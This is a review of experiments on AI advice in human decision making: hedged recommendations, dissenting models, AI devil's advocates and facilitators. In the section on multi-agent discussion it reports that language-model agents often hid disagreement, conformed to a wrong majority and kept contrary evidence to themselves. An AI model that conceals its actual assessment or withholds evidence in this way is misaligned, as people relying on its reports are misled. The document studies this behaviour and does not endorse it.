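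Kornowicz also cites support for other parts of Miller's proposal. Cresswell and colleagues found that people classified images more accurately when the AI gave them a shortlist of likely answers. Gajos and Mamykina found that people who received an explanation without a recommendation made better decisions and learned more. Neither experiment required people to request evidence against an option they already favoured, and getting people to do that may be the hardest part of Miller's proposal.

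Another approach is to let a second model make the opposing case. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, asked 178 people to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. The main AI was right about 87% of reviews in general, and the second model about 79%. The researchers selected 20 reviews on which the two disagreed, including eight that the main AI got wrong. Everyone saw the main AI's prediction, in one of four formats:

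- the prediction alone
- the prediction with the words that supported it highlighted
- the prediction and its supporting words, followed by the second model's opposite prediction and the words supporting that
- the prediction with the main AI's evidence for both answers highlighted in different colours

People who saw the second model's opposing explanation followed the main AI's mistakes significantly less often than those who saw only the words supporting the main AI's prediction. They also followed them less often than people who saw evidence for both sides from the main AI alone, in the two-colour format, so having more to read or seeing both sides does not fully explain the improvement. The second prediction may have mattered because it showed that a reasonable system could reach the opposite conclusion, whereas the two-colour format showed opposing evidence that had not changed the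 main AI's prediction.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. Reingold and colleagues take this as a good sign, because people who had only become more suspicious of a mostly correct AI would have become less accurate. But gains and losses may have cancelled out, for example if people avoided two more of the AI's eight mistakes but also rejected two more of its 12 correct predictions. In Bansal and colleagues' pilot study, the losses in accuracy from two-sided highlighting outweighed the gains.

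### Disagreement between AIs

Asch found that one ally who broke the majority's unanimity greatly reduced conformity. Tsuchiya and Baba tested whether a dissenting AI has a similar effect in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026). They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, and each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again.

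For each case, participants gave an answer and rated their confidence. They then saw predictions from one, three or five AIs, each with a short written explanation, and gave a final answer. To make sure participants read the explanations, the researchers asked them which facts the AIs had emphasised. The AIs were decision trees, simple models that reach a prediction through a series of questions about the case. Each was right on 35 of the 50 cases (70%), but they made different mistakes.

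People with three AI advisers did better than people with one on the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task (about 68% against 64%), but not significantly better on the reoffending task. Five AIs brought no significant improvement over one on any task. In theory, more advisers should help, because a majority of three would be right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84% if their errors were independent.

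How strongly the AIs agreed had a larger effect on how people used their advice. Tsuchiya and Baba measured relative self-reliance, which here is the share of right first answers that people kept when most of the AIs were wrong. The table compares it with the share of wrong first answers that people corrected when most of the AIs were right. All figures are for panels of three AIs.

| Task | Agreement among the AIs | Right first answers kept | Wrong first answers corrected |
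|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Income | One dissents | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Reoffending | One dissents | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Dating | Unanimous | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Dating | One dissents | 0.65 | 0.37 |

On the income task, a dissenting AI made people more likely to keep their own answers but no better at judging when they should. People kept three-fifths of their right answers when one AI dissented, compared with only about a fifth when three AIs unanimously disagreed with them. But with a dissenter, they also corrected about half as many of their wrong answers when the majority was right. Where a person's first answer conflicted with the majority's, final accuracy was 57% with unanimous AIs and 51% with a dissenter.

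Disagreement was also less useful when it was nearly even. When one of five AIs dissented, people's final answers were more accurate than their first ones on all three tasks. When the AIs split three to two, accuracy did not improve significantly on any task. Confidence on the income task fell from 3.8 to 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Tsuchiya and Baba think so many conflicting opinions confused people, but a three-to-two majority is also weaker evidence than a larger one, so people had less to gain from it.

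Their participants seem to have treated agreement mainly as evidence of correctness. One wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". Another wrote, "I felt I had to go along", which sounds more like normative conformity, but average ratings of pressure from the AIs were below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. For 88 of the participants, the researchers gave three AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone, but this did not change accuracy or reliance.

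The comparison between unanimous and divided AIs may partly reflect how difficult the cases were, because Tsuchiya and Baba randomly assigned the number of AIs but not how often they agreed. If all three AIs get a case wrong, its details are probably misleading. A participant who got such a case right may have been guessing, and would give up a guess more easily than a considered answer. Each participant also probably saw few cases in which they first answered correctly and all the AIs then gave the same wrong answer, so 0.21 is a rough estimate. Researchers could separate the effect of dissent from the difficulty of the case by showing everyone the same cases and randomly hiding or revealing the dissenting AI.

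### A second opinion from another person

A colleague's disagreement might carry more weight than an AI's, because a colleague can be disappointed or offended. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, studied second opinions where no such relationship existed. In three experiments, people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI that was right on 15 of 20 reviews. Many also saw another crowd worker's judgement of the same review, without reasons.

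In the first experiment, with 428 people, the second opinions came from workers who had agreed with the AI on about 77%, 51% or 30% of the reviews. All three kinds reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, and the effects were largest when the second opinions disagreed with the AI most often. Accuracy did not change significantly. Even with the workers who usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by 12.0 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6.1. Because the AI was right three-quarters of the time, the smaller effect applied to three times as many cases:

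0.25 × 12.0 − 0.75 × 6.1 = −1.6 points

At these rates, second opinions would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about two-thirds of the time. A hospital particularly worried about missing the AI's mistakes might still accept lower overall accuracy to catch more of them.

The second experiment, with 516 people, presented the same second opinions as coming from either a person or another AI. The label made no significant difference to how people relied on the main AI. Lu and colleagues suggest that people judge how good the main AI is by the amount of disagreement, and trust it less overall instead of working out who is right in each case. They recommend giving reasons with second opinions. Reingold and colleagues highlighted each model's evidence but also found no significant gain in accuracy.

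In the third experiment, 336 people could request second opinions, but only about a third ever did. The most promising result came from 31 people who requested opinions from workers who usually agreed with the AI. They followed 47% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 61% for similar people who didn't have the option, and they didn't reject significantly more of its right answers. This may be because they asked slightly more often when the AI was wrong, and opinions that usually agree with a fairly good AI are less likely to mislead. But the analysis was exploratory, and people who ask for a second opinion may differ from others in ways that matching by age, education and similar traits can't account for.

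Members of a hiring panel could ask one another for second opinions. The person giving the opinion could explain it, answer questions and defend it, which was not possible with the one-word judgements that Lu and colleagues' participants received.

### Whether several AIs are several opinions

Tsuchiya and Baba's decision trees never saw one another's predictions. But some newer systems have several language models, or several copies of one model, discuss a question before giving a joint answer. Their agreement may look like the judgement of several advisers when it mostly reflects whichever answer had the most support at the start.

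*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of 20 language-model agents discussed policies such as a compulsory return to the office. The researcher assigned 16 agents a private view against the policy and four a view in favour. Across eight models, the opponents avoided stating their opposition 64% to 94% of the time. Their instructions said that they wanted to fit in and were probably in the minority, but without those instructions they still conformed 52% to 92% of the time. One agent then objected openly and asked whether anyone else had doubts. For seven of the eight models, this led to a large rise in opposition in at most 26% of scenarios, and for one of those seven it never did.

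These rates are approximate because YS counted neutral remarks as conformity and classified statements by keywords. The agents also played roles the researcher had written, and they discussed policies rather than questions with a right answer.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, examined questions that do have right answers, including hidden-profile tasks. They compared what each agent told the group with what it answered in a separate query that no other agent could see. This allowed them to estimate three rates:

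- c, how often an agent whose private answer differs from the majority's states the majority's answer instead
- a, how often an agent that does this also switches its private answer
- γ, how much more often agents that openly disagree with others move towards the right answer than away from it

When nearly all the agents start out wrong, the share that is privately right changes in each round by a factor of about 1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ. Discussion can rescue the group only if this factor is above 1, which requires c to be below a critical value:

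c* = γ ÷ (γ + a)

Suppose a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, so the critical value is about 0.55. If agents hide their disagreement 40% of the time, the factor is 1.16, and the correct minority grows by 16% in a round. If they hide it 70% of the time, the factor is 0.83, and the minority shrinks until the group agrees on the wrong answer.

In experiments with nine language models, discussion improved accuracy less the further c rose above its critical value. Telling models to answer honestly made them withhold less dissent and made discussion more useful, while telling them to value cohesion did the reverse. Models that reason at length before answering withheld less dissent but were more likely to adopt the majority's answer privately. They also tended to share evidence that supported their own answer and keep contrary evidence to themselves, much as people do in hidden-profile tasks. Mansuri and colleagues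 use "private answer" to mean what the separate query returned and do not claim that the model believes it.

These results mean that agreement among five AI reviewers may be little more informative to a committee than a single recommendation. The committee would learn more from the answers each AI gave before seeing the others'. Even then, AIs trained on similar data may make the same mistakes independently. Committee members can't easily detect such shared mistakes from five matching verdicts, and Tsuchiya and Baba's participants abandoned most of their correct answers about income when AI panels unanimously disagreed with them.

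### A hiring recommendation in two versions

Suppose a museum wants to hire a head of visitor services and has two finalists, Dana and Luis. An AI system has read their applications but has no information about the interviews. It might give the panel a one-sided recommendation:

> Hire Dana. She has eleven years' experience in visitor services, has managed a team of thirty and scored highest on the written exercise. She is clearly the stronger candidate.

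With the same files and the same preferred candidate, it could instead invite dissent:

> I'm not sure, but I would choose Dana. She has eleven years' experience and a team of thirty (CV, page 1), and she scored higher on the written exercise, 82 to 78 (assessor's notes). However, she left two of her last three jobs within a year (CV, page 2). Half as many staff now leave Luis's department each year as when he took over (reference, page 1), but he has never managed more than twelve people (CV, page 1). Three models assessed the files separately. Two chose Dana, and one chose Luis because it gave more weight to his record of keeping staff. None of the models had information about the interviews.

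The table gives the evidence for each change and the main reason for caution.

| What the second version changes | Evidence for the change | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| It opens with "I'm not sure, but" | First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy in the experiment by Kim and colleagues | Hedging good advice leads people to reject it |
| It gives evidence for and against both candidates | Evidence on each option improved decisions in the experiment by Le and colleagues | Kornowicz found no significant improvement when people had to request the evidence |
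| It shows all the evidence without a click | Le and colleagues showed some evidence from the start and had better results than Kornowicz | The two experiments differed in other ways too |
| It says where each fact comes from | *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises an experiment that linked source citations to less over-reliance | Members may trust a citation without opening it |
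| It reports a dissenting model | People kept more right answers when one of three AIs dissented, as Tsuchiya and Baba found | They also corrected fewer wrong answers |
| It gives the dissenting model's reason | An opposing explanation reduced over-reliance in the experiment by Reingold and colleagues | Overall accuracy did not improve significantly |
| It says that the models worked separately | Agents that discuss a question often hide dissent, as Mansuri and colleagues and YS found | Models with similar training can still share mistakes |
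| It mentions the missing interviews | None of these experiments tested such a line; the reasoning is that it tells members what they know and the AI doesn't | Members may give too much weight to a good interview |

The second version gives a panel member who prefers Luis several things to cite: the AI's uncertainty, Dana's short stays in two jobs and one model's vote for Luis. With the first version, that member would have to raise the case for Luis without help. But the second version is much longer, and a busy panel might read only its opening line and the two-to-one vote. The panel would then learn that the AI favors Dana but is unsure, which is about what it would learn from a confidence score.

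The museum would also have to show only real disagreement. If all three models chose Dana, the display should show that, even though unanimity would make the recommendation harder to resist. If the system added doubts and opposing votes to every recommendation, the panel would soon learn to ignore them. Until then, if the recommendations were right nine times in ten, the results of Kim and Lu and their colleagues suggest that the doubts would spoil more good decisions than they saved.

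## Does an AI devil's advocate improve group decisions?

A panel might learn to ignore a devil's advocate too, because the advocate objects whether or not there is good reason to. But unlike a paragraph on a screen, an advocate can join the discussion and answer back. Several teams have built AI systems that do this and tested them in groups, so most of the evidence here concerns groups rather than individuals. Psychologists had already studied human devil's advocates for decades, and their results are a reason to expect less of AI ones.

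### What human devil's advocates achieved

The Catholic Church created the role of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against each candidate for sainthood, and Janis later included it among his remedies for groupthink. It has a fairly good record in experiments. In *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk review more than 20 years of research and report that devil's advocacy improved group performance compared with expert advice that had no built-in conflict. So did dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes a rival plan.

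The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that assigning someone to disagree would give groups the benefits of disagreement. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), she describes two experiments that compared a devil's advocate with authentic dissent, from someone who holds the dissenting view.

In the first, four people sat at a table divided by partitions and discussed by computer how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. All favoured less than $150,000. Each then read messages that seemed to come from the other three but were written by the experimenters. Two of the supposed colleagues agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, argued for a high award out of conviction, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Both kinds of dissenter used identical arguments.

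Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons for the view they already held.

The second experiment tested whether a better devil's advocate could be as effective as authentic dissent. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds with an accomplice who typed from a script. Participants either didn't know the advocate's real opinion, knew that the advocate privately agreed with the majority, or knew that the advocate believed the arguments in the script. None of these three versions significantly changed the number or quality of the solutions that participants later proposed, whereas authentic dissent using the same script did.

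Stefan Schulz-Hardt and two co-authors found a similar difference among people with more experience of organisations. For *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), they put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all the members favoured the same option, in others they disagreed, and some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) later found with 135 groups that differences in members' initial preferences led to better decisions on a hidden-profile task.

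These findings don't show that devil's advocates are useless. Nemeth measured thoughts and proposed solutions, not whether groups decided correctly. Her results also don't help a committee whose members already agree, because it has no authentic dissenter and can only choose between an artificial objection and none.

### When the objector is an AI

A human devil's advocate may argue weakly for a position they don't believe in, and may worry about losing their place in the group. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, hoped that a language model could avoid both problems. It can argue any side, and no group member has to take the blame for its arguments.

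An AI that objects on instruction is playing a role. Its designers decide which side it will take before anyone has seen the case, so the fact that it objects is not evidence that the advice is wrong. Suppose an AI adviser is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and an advocate opposes every recommendation. After hearing an objection, the group should still think the advice is 70% likely to be right, unless the argument itself is persuasive. Now suppose the objection comes from a second model that judged the case separately, is also right 70% of the time, and makes independent mistakes. The two models disagree only when exactly one of them is right, and they are equally accurate, so the chance that the first is right falls to 50%.

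But information alone can't explain Nemeth's results. When everyone knew the devil's advocate believed the argument, they had the same evidence as with an authentic dissenter, and the advocate still didn't help. Nemeth suggests that role-playing shows none of the courage of real dissent, and that people treat a role-player differently because they can't persuade someone who is acting a part. Both explanations apply to an AI advocate, since it has no reputation to risk and won't give up its assigned side. The second model in the experiment by Reingold and colleagues was closer to an authentic dissenter because it had reached the opposite answer without being told to disagree.

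Hiding the AI's role doesn't solve the problem either. In *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human–AI Collaboration*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) had 224 students invent film plots in 97 online groups of three. In some groups, one member was secretly an AI with a supportive or contrarian persona. The ten-minute chats with the contrarian contained more challenge and reflection, though most of the challenges came from the AI itself. Those groups' plots were no more creative, and the students in them were less satisfied and reported less psychological safety, the sense that they could speak up without embarrassment or punishment.

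A contrarian that people take for a colleague can therefore fail to produce the benefits that Nemeth found. This may be because her accomplices defended a single position throughout, whereas a contrarian persona criticizes whatever others propose. However, the related study *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) found that contrarian AI members led groups to connect their claims more closely to evidence.

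### Opposing the AI or opposing the majority

After finding in 2023 that groups over-relied on AI advice more than individuals did, Chiang's team tested whether an AI devil's advocate could reduce the problem. They again asked people to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, but this time they built the AI adviser themselves and deliberately made it flawed by excluding Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences from its training data. The resulting model, RiskComp, made correct predictions for 66% of defendants in a test set but only 48% of those who resembled the excluded group.

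The online experiment involved 350 people in 120 groups. Participants first judged eight practice cases and learned the right answers. RiskComp was right on six of them, and none involved the kind of defendant it handled badly, so participants could not have noticed the flaw. Each group then judged eight more defendants, including two of that kind. RiskComp averaged only about 56% accuracy on the cases the researchers selected for this stage.

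For each defendant, members recorded their own predictions, saw RiskComp's, discussed the case in a text chat and then made final predictions. The majority's answer became the group's decision, and each member earned a 40-cent bonus if it was right. Groups started with three members, but some later lost one.

Twenty-four groups had no advocate. Each of the others had one of four versions, all based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The advocate opposed either RiskComp's recommendation or most members' initial answer. It either posted three short criticisms at the start and then stayed silent, or took part throughout.

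The interactive version went through up to three steps whenever someone posted a message:

1. It classified the intent of the message as analysis of the case, a question to the others, or neither. It continued only if the message contained analysis.
2. It classified the speaker's stance. It continued only if the speaker agreed with whatever the advocate had to oppose.
3. It read the whole discussion and wrote one or two sentences challenging the speaker's reasoning.

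Suppose RiskComp has predicted that a man will reoffend, and the advocate's task is to oppose RiskComp. The table shows how the advocate should treat four invented messages.

| Message | Intent | Stance | Advocate's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nine earlier arrests, so he'll do it again" | Analysis | Agrees with RiskComp | Challenges the reasoning |
| "He's 58 and the charge is minor, so I say no" | Analysis | Disagrees with RiskComp | None |
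| "What did everyone else put?" | Question | Not checked | None |
| "OK, ready" | Neither | Not checked | None |

This advocate questions people who agree with the AI but not those who doubt it. A lone doubter therefore gains something like the ally who reduced conformity in Asch's experiments.

On a yes-or-no question, an advocate against the majority defends the AI's advice whenever most members initially disagreed with it. This advocate can therefore push a group towards wrong advice as well as away from it, which may be one reason that neither version of it significantly changed accuracy or reliance. Chiang and colleagues suggest two other reasons. GPT-3.5 may not have argued well enough to move a majority, or its criticism may have made members less confident and less willing to talk.

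Of the four advocates, only the interactive one that opposed RiskComp significantly raised accuracy. The effect was 0.135 standardised units (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269, p = 0.047). To standardise the scores, the researchers took each group's result on a case, subtracted the average for all groups that judged the same case, and divided by the standard deviation. A right-or-wrong score has a standard deviation of about 0.5 at most, so the gain was no more than about seven percentage points, or half a case in eight, with an interval from almost zero to about 13 points.

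None of the advocates significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice, the problem that prompted the experiment. The advocate that posted three criticisms of RiskComp and then stopped may have made groups follow right advice more often (p = 0.062), which is surprising because it argued against that advice. Perhaps members examined the recommendation, found it sound and trusted it more, but the result could also be due to chance.

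The interactive advocate against RiskComp led groups to write about 198 more words than groups without an advocate. In the chat logs, interactive advocates sometimes asked quiet members for their views, although nobody had programmed them to. They also sometimes corrected misreadings, such as when someone mistook a 21-year-old for a juvenile.

Groups with this advocate were the most accurate, but their members rated their own performance at 4.11 on a five-point scale, the lowest of any condition. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.82, compared with 4.41 in groups without an advocate, and also found it less precise. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made people uncomfortable. Lower confidence may also have been realistic, because the task was hard and a long discussion could reveal how little anyone knew. Whatever the reason, a committee that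 judged the tool by how its meetings felt would probably stop using it.

### How much weight the result can bear

The gain in accuracy only just reached statistical significance, and it was one of several comparisons. Even if none of the four advocates had any effect, there would be up to a 19% chance that at least one would appear to change accuracy at the usual threshold of p = 0.05. A standard correction for four comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0125, and this result's p-value was well above that. The researchers also tested two measures of reliance, and repeated every test for different kinds of defendant.

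Most of the gain came from defendants similar to those in RiskComp's training data. Groups needed the advocate most for the kind of defendant missing from that data, but its benefit there was least certain. The interactive advocates seemed to reduce reliance on wrong advice in these cases, but the difference was not significant. The advocate received RiskComp's predictions without any details of how the researchers had trained it, so it had no particular basis for challenging these predictions more strongly. Chiang and colleagues suggest giving the advocate information about the training data.

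The results also cover only people who finished the experiment. Some dropped out or were removed for inactivity, and the researchers don't know whether the advocate caused any of them to leave. Participants were anonymous strangers without expertise, as in the 2023 experiment.

A more capable model might do better, because some of the advocate's failings were those of an early system. It was slow, so its replies sometimes arrived after the conversation had moved on. It repeated itself, and one participant responded, "Let the devil dance by its own". It also asked about facts that weren't in the defendant's file, which annoyed people who had no way to find out. Such questions could be useful on a real committee. If an advocate asked the grant panel why the earlier sensors had failed, for example, Omar could answer.

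No one seems to have repeated the experiment with a stronger model. The closest newer studies used different tasks and measured different outcomes, so the accuracy result still comes from 28 groups with the successful advocate and 24 without one. A stronger model would also argue more persuasively against good advice, so it might not make groups more accurate.

### One junior and three seniors

Chiang's participants had equal status, but in many real groups the person with doubts has the most to lose by voicing them. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, created this situation with 96 people in South Korea, in 24 groups of four. They randomly made three members of each group "seniors" and one a "junior".

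The groups made two business decisions: whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. Each decision had a safe option, a bold one and an unattractive compromise. Seniors were instructed to protect the company's stability and juniors to prove themselves with bold choices, which reliably led them to prefer different options. Labels in the chat showed everyone's rank. The seniors would decide together whether the junior deserved a bonus, although everyone received the same pay in the end.

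Every group made one decision without AI and one with a GPT-4o-based agent that posted a message after every eight turns. For half the groups, the agent wrote its own counterarguments to the emerging consensus. It first acknowledged the majority's view and then asked a gentle question.

For the other half, the junior could also send the agent private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own opinion. The seniors didn't know about this channel. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same research group, explains that the design was meant to bring the junior's view to the group without exposing the junior to pressure. An ordinary anonymous message would not have worked, because three seniors who agree can easily guess who sent it. The agent therefore kept posting its own counterarguments as well, to disguise which ones came from the junior.

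The table gives the juniors' average responses. The ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Juniors' responses | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

When the AI wrote its own counterarguments, juniors felt less marginalised and were more satisfied with the process and the decision. In interviews, participants described a more open atmosphere. One junior said, "I felt like I wasn't the only one who stood out". But psychological safety did not improve, so juniors may have enjoyed the discussion more without feeling freer to disagree.

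Relaying the junior's messages had nearly the opposite effect. Juniors typed more, but the increase was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and they sent no more messages than before. They felt less safe, more marginalised and less influential, while the seniors' ratings hardly changed.

The interviews suggest why. Seniors often dismissed the agent, and one explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it". This didn't hurt the junior when the point was the AI's own, but when the agent was relaying the junior's message, the junior watched the group dismiss an idea that they couldn't defend or claim as theirs. Juniors also had to wait up to eight turns for the agent to speak, and one found its rewording too formal. In practice, an organisation would normally tell everyone about the channel, and seniors might then suspect that the junior was behind every AI objection.

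The experiment can't show whether either design improved decisions, because the tasks had no right answer. Groups chose the option that seniors preferred about 80% of the time, so counterarguments made juniors happier with decisions that mostly went against them, without significantly increasing their sense of influence. Juniors may have been happier because they got a fairer hearing. But an AI might also make a group feel it has considered the alternatives when its decision was already settled, which would hide premature consensus instead of preventing it.

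Each AI design also had only 12 juniors, and the researchers did not measure how much power the seniors seemed to have. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by the same team, which also found that AI counterarguments raised satisfaction, especially among juniors. That experiment involved 48 people and used nearly the same tasks and the same model, so it adds little independent evidence.

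### When dissent becomes routine

*Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, argues that a devil's advocate gains little by challenging the dominant view vigorously, and that the exercise becomes "a mere formality" unless the advocate means what they say.

An AI advocate avoids part of this problem because it doesn't go easy on colleagues to stay popular, and it can respond to each new argument for as long as the discussion lasts. But dissent becomes a ritual partly because the group stops listening, and an AI may be easier to ignore than a person. The seniors in Lee's study ignored it during a single 20-minute task, and some of Chiang's participants gave up on it within eight cases. None of these experiments had people work with an advocate for months.

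Lee and colleagues suggest making the AI's objections harder to ignore. Before voting, each member could write a short reply to the AI's point or update their rating of the options. They also propose having the AI object when a group converges quickly or keeps repeating its agreement without new evidence. Compulsory replies could become another formality, but less frequent objections might at least hold people's attention.

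Some evidence also suggests that people will reconsider without a believable opponent. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) asked 45 design students, each working alone, to redesign a city website for reporting problems such as potholes. After a first draft, one group reflected on their work, another followed written steps for thinking about conflicts between the people affected, and a third received objections in those people's names from an AI agent based on GPT-4.1. Both the written steps and the agent led students to report more reconsideration and make more improvements than reflection alone. Students with the agent also generated and discarded more ideas.

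If a page of questions can achieve much of this, a committee may not need an AI devil's advocate. But these students didn't face a majority or have colleagues they wanted to impress. Nemeth's results suggest that a group might respond to the same questions by defending what it already believes.

### Whether people leave the objecting to the AI

If a committee knows that the AI will object, its members may stop objecting themselves. The AI could also argue a point poorly and make it harder for a better-informed member to raise it again. Suppose an AI advocate raises a vague worry about Dana's short stays in two jobs, and the museum panel dismisses it. A panel member who knows why she left would then have to reopen a point that the others consider settled. In an extreme case, the seniors in Lee's experiment discounted a human's objection because the relayed message appeared to come from a machine.

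An artificial objection could instead make it easier for people to raise real ones. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a challenge to the majority "actually liberates people" even when the challenger is wrong, which fits Asch's results. She was talking about human challengers, but one of Lee's senior participants similarly said that the junior seemed more willing to give an opinion with the AI on their side.

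There is no clear sign that people fell silent. Juniors typed slightly less when the AI wrote its own counterarguments, but the difference was not significant, and Chiang's groups wrote more with the advocate than without it. However, a group can write more because its members are answering the AI. A better test would count the objections that people raised before the AI did and check whether that number fell over several meetings.

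For now, the safest design seems to be an AI that openly raises its own concern and then asks whether anyone shares it. AI facilitators go further by focusing on what members know instead of opposing their views. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), they raised the share of correct group decisions from 32.6% to 56.5%.

### Objecting to good advice

A devil's advocate that opposes every recommendation also opposes the correct ones. RiskComp was wrong in more than 40% of the selected cases, so objections to it were often justified. With a more accurate adviser, most objections would be mistaken.

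As with hedges and second opinions, an advocate's net effect depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI is right 56% of the time, an advocate improves accuracy only if the increase in the share of wrong advice that groups reject is more than about 1.3 times the increase in the share of right advice they reject. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the first increase must be more than nine times the second. An advocate that helped groups use RiskComp could therefore harm groups with a more accurate AI, even if it affected their discussions in the same way.

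Nemeth would reply that dissent helps people think even when the dissenter is wrong, but she found this effect with authentic dissenters, not with devil's advocates. Chiang's results are more encouraging, because none of the devil's advocates in that experiment made groups significantly less likely to follow correct advice. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest drop, which would matter when the adviser is usually right.

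To reduce needless objections, designers could have the advocate speak only when a second model, judging each case separately, disagrees with the AI adviser. Suppose both models are right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. In 100 cases they would disagree about 18 times, and the adviser would be wrong in nine of those. The advocate would then object 18 times instead of 100 and still challenge nine of the adviser's ten mistakes. Its objections would also reflect real disagreement between the models. In practice, models often share mistakes, so the advocate would miss more than one in ten of the adviser's mistakes, and in those cases the group would hear no objection unless a member raised one.

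## Can AI draw out what members keep to themselves?

Some objections depend on facts that no AI has. On the grant panel, only Omar knows that the earlier sensors failed because of their batteries, so a second model reading the same application could not raise the point. An AI that takes part in the discussion could ask Omar what he knows, or mention the fact itself if the foundation's files contain it. Researchers have tested both approaches with groups, mostly using hidden profiles.

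### Getting everyone to speak

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 1,475 people, committing to their main test in advance. Groups of five had ten minutes in a text chat to choose which of three fictional cities should host an international sporting event. There were ten facts about each city. Counting each favourable fact as plus one and each unfavourable fact as minus one, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member saw only some of the facts, and these made Myloria look best to all five.

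The researchers randomly assigned the 281 groups to one of four conditions:

- no facilitator
- a message before the discussion, reminding members that they might have different information and should share it
- a sixth participant who acted as facilitator
- GPT-4o as facilitator, which posted a message every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it

Human and AI facilitators had the same basic instructions: make sure everyone shares what they know, and keep track of the pros and cons. Neither had any facts about the cities.

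| | No facilitator | Reminder | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five members shared at least one fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The facts mentioned favoured the best city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator, and about 2.5 more than groups with a human one, without writing more messages. Much of the gain seems to have come from the quietest members. The AI addressed someone directly in 68% of its messages, for example "Red, we haven't heard from you". Human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs, and nearly a quarter of the humans never did. Participants rated the AI as better than human facilitators at drawing out and summarising information, but also as more distracting.

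The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. The differences in the table's last row could be due to chance, but the experiment was large enough to make a big benefit unlikely. A rough 95% confidence interval calculated from these percentages runs from 23 percentage points worse than no facilitator to six points better.

The main obstacle seems to have been how groups used the facts. Even without a facilitator, 60% of groups mentioned enough facts to favour Eldoron, but only about half as many chose it. The AI's prompting raised that share by only three percentage points, so most of the extra facts did not change which city looked best. A point in Myloria's score also influenced the choice between the two cities 86% more than a point in Eldoron's did. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that members kept focusing on the city they had liked at the start, and that listing facts may have left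 less time for weighing them. The scoring also gives every fact equal weight, and a group that cared most about transport or the weather might have had good reasons to choose differently.

### When a facilitator did help

The AI facilitators in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* had no information about how the options compared either, but they did improve decisions. In that experiment, 138 groups of three chose one of three candidates for a professorship. The candidates were rated average, good or exceptional on ten criteria, and participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings.

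The facilitator, based on GPT-5, could summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member or argue for another candidate when agreement came too quickly. After each new message, it scored how helpful each action would be from 0 to 100, and spoke only if the highest score was above 70. In some groups everyone saw its messages, while in others each member had a private facilitator. Both versions led 26 of 46 groups to the right answer, compared with 15 of 46 without a facilitator.

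Several differences might explain why this facilitator succeeded where GPT-4o had not. Each member's information favoured a different candidate, so one person in every group had reason to prefer the right one, and no group had to overcome an initial majority for a wrong one. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had already found that groups make better decisions when their members start with different preferences. The best candidate was also easier to recognise, because members only had to compare the number of exceptional ratings, which the AI's summaries provided. The facilitator also chose when to speak instead of following a schedule, and it used a newer model. Because the two experiments differed in all these ways at once, it is unclear which difference mattered most.

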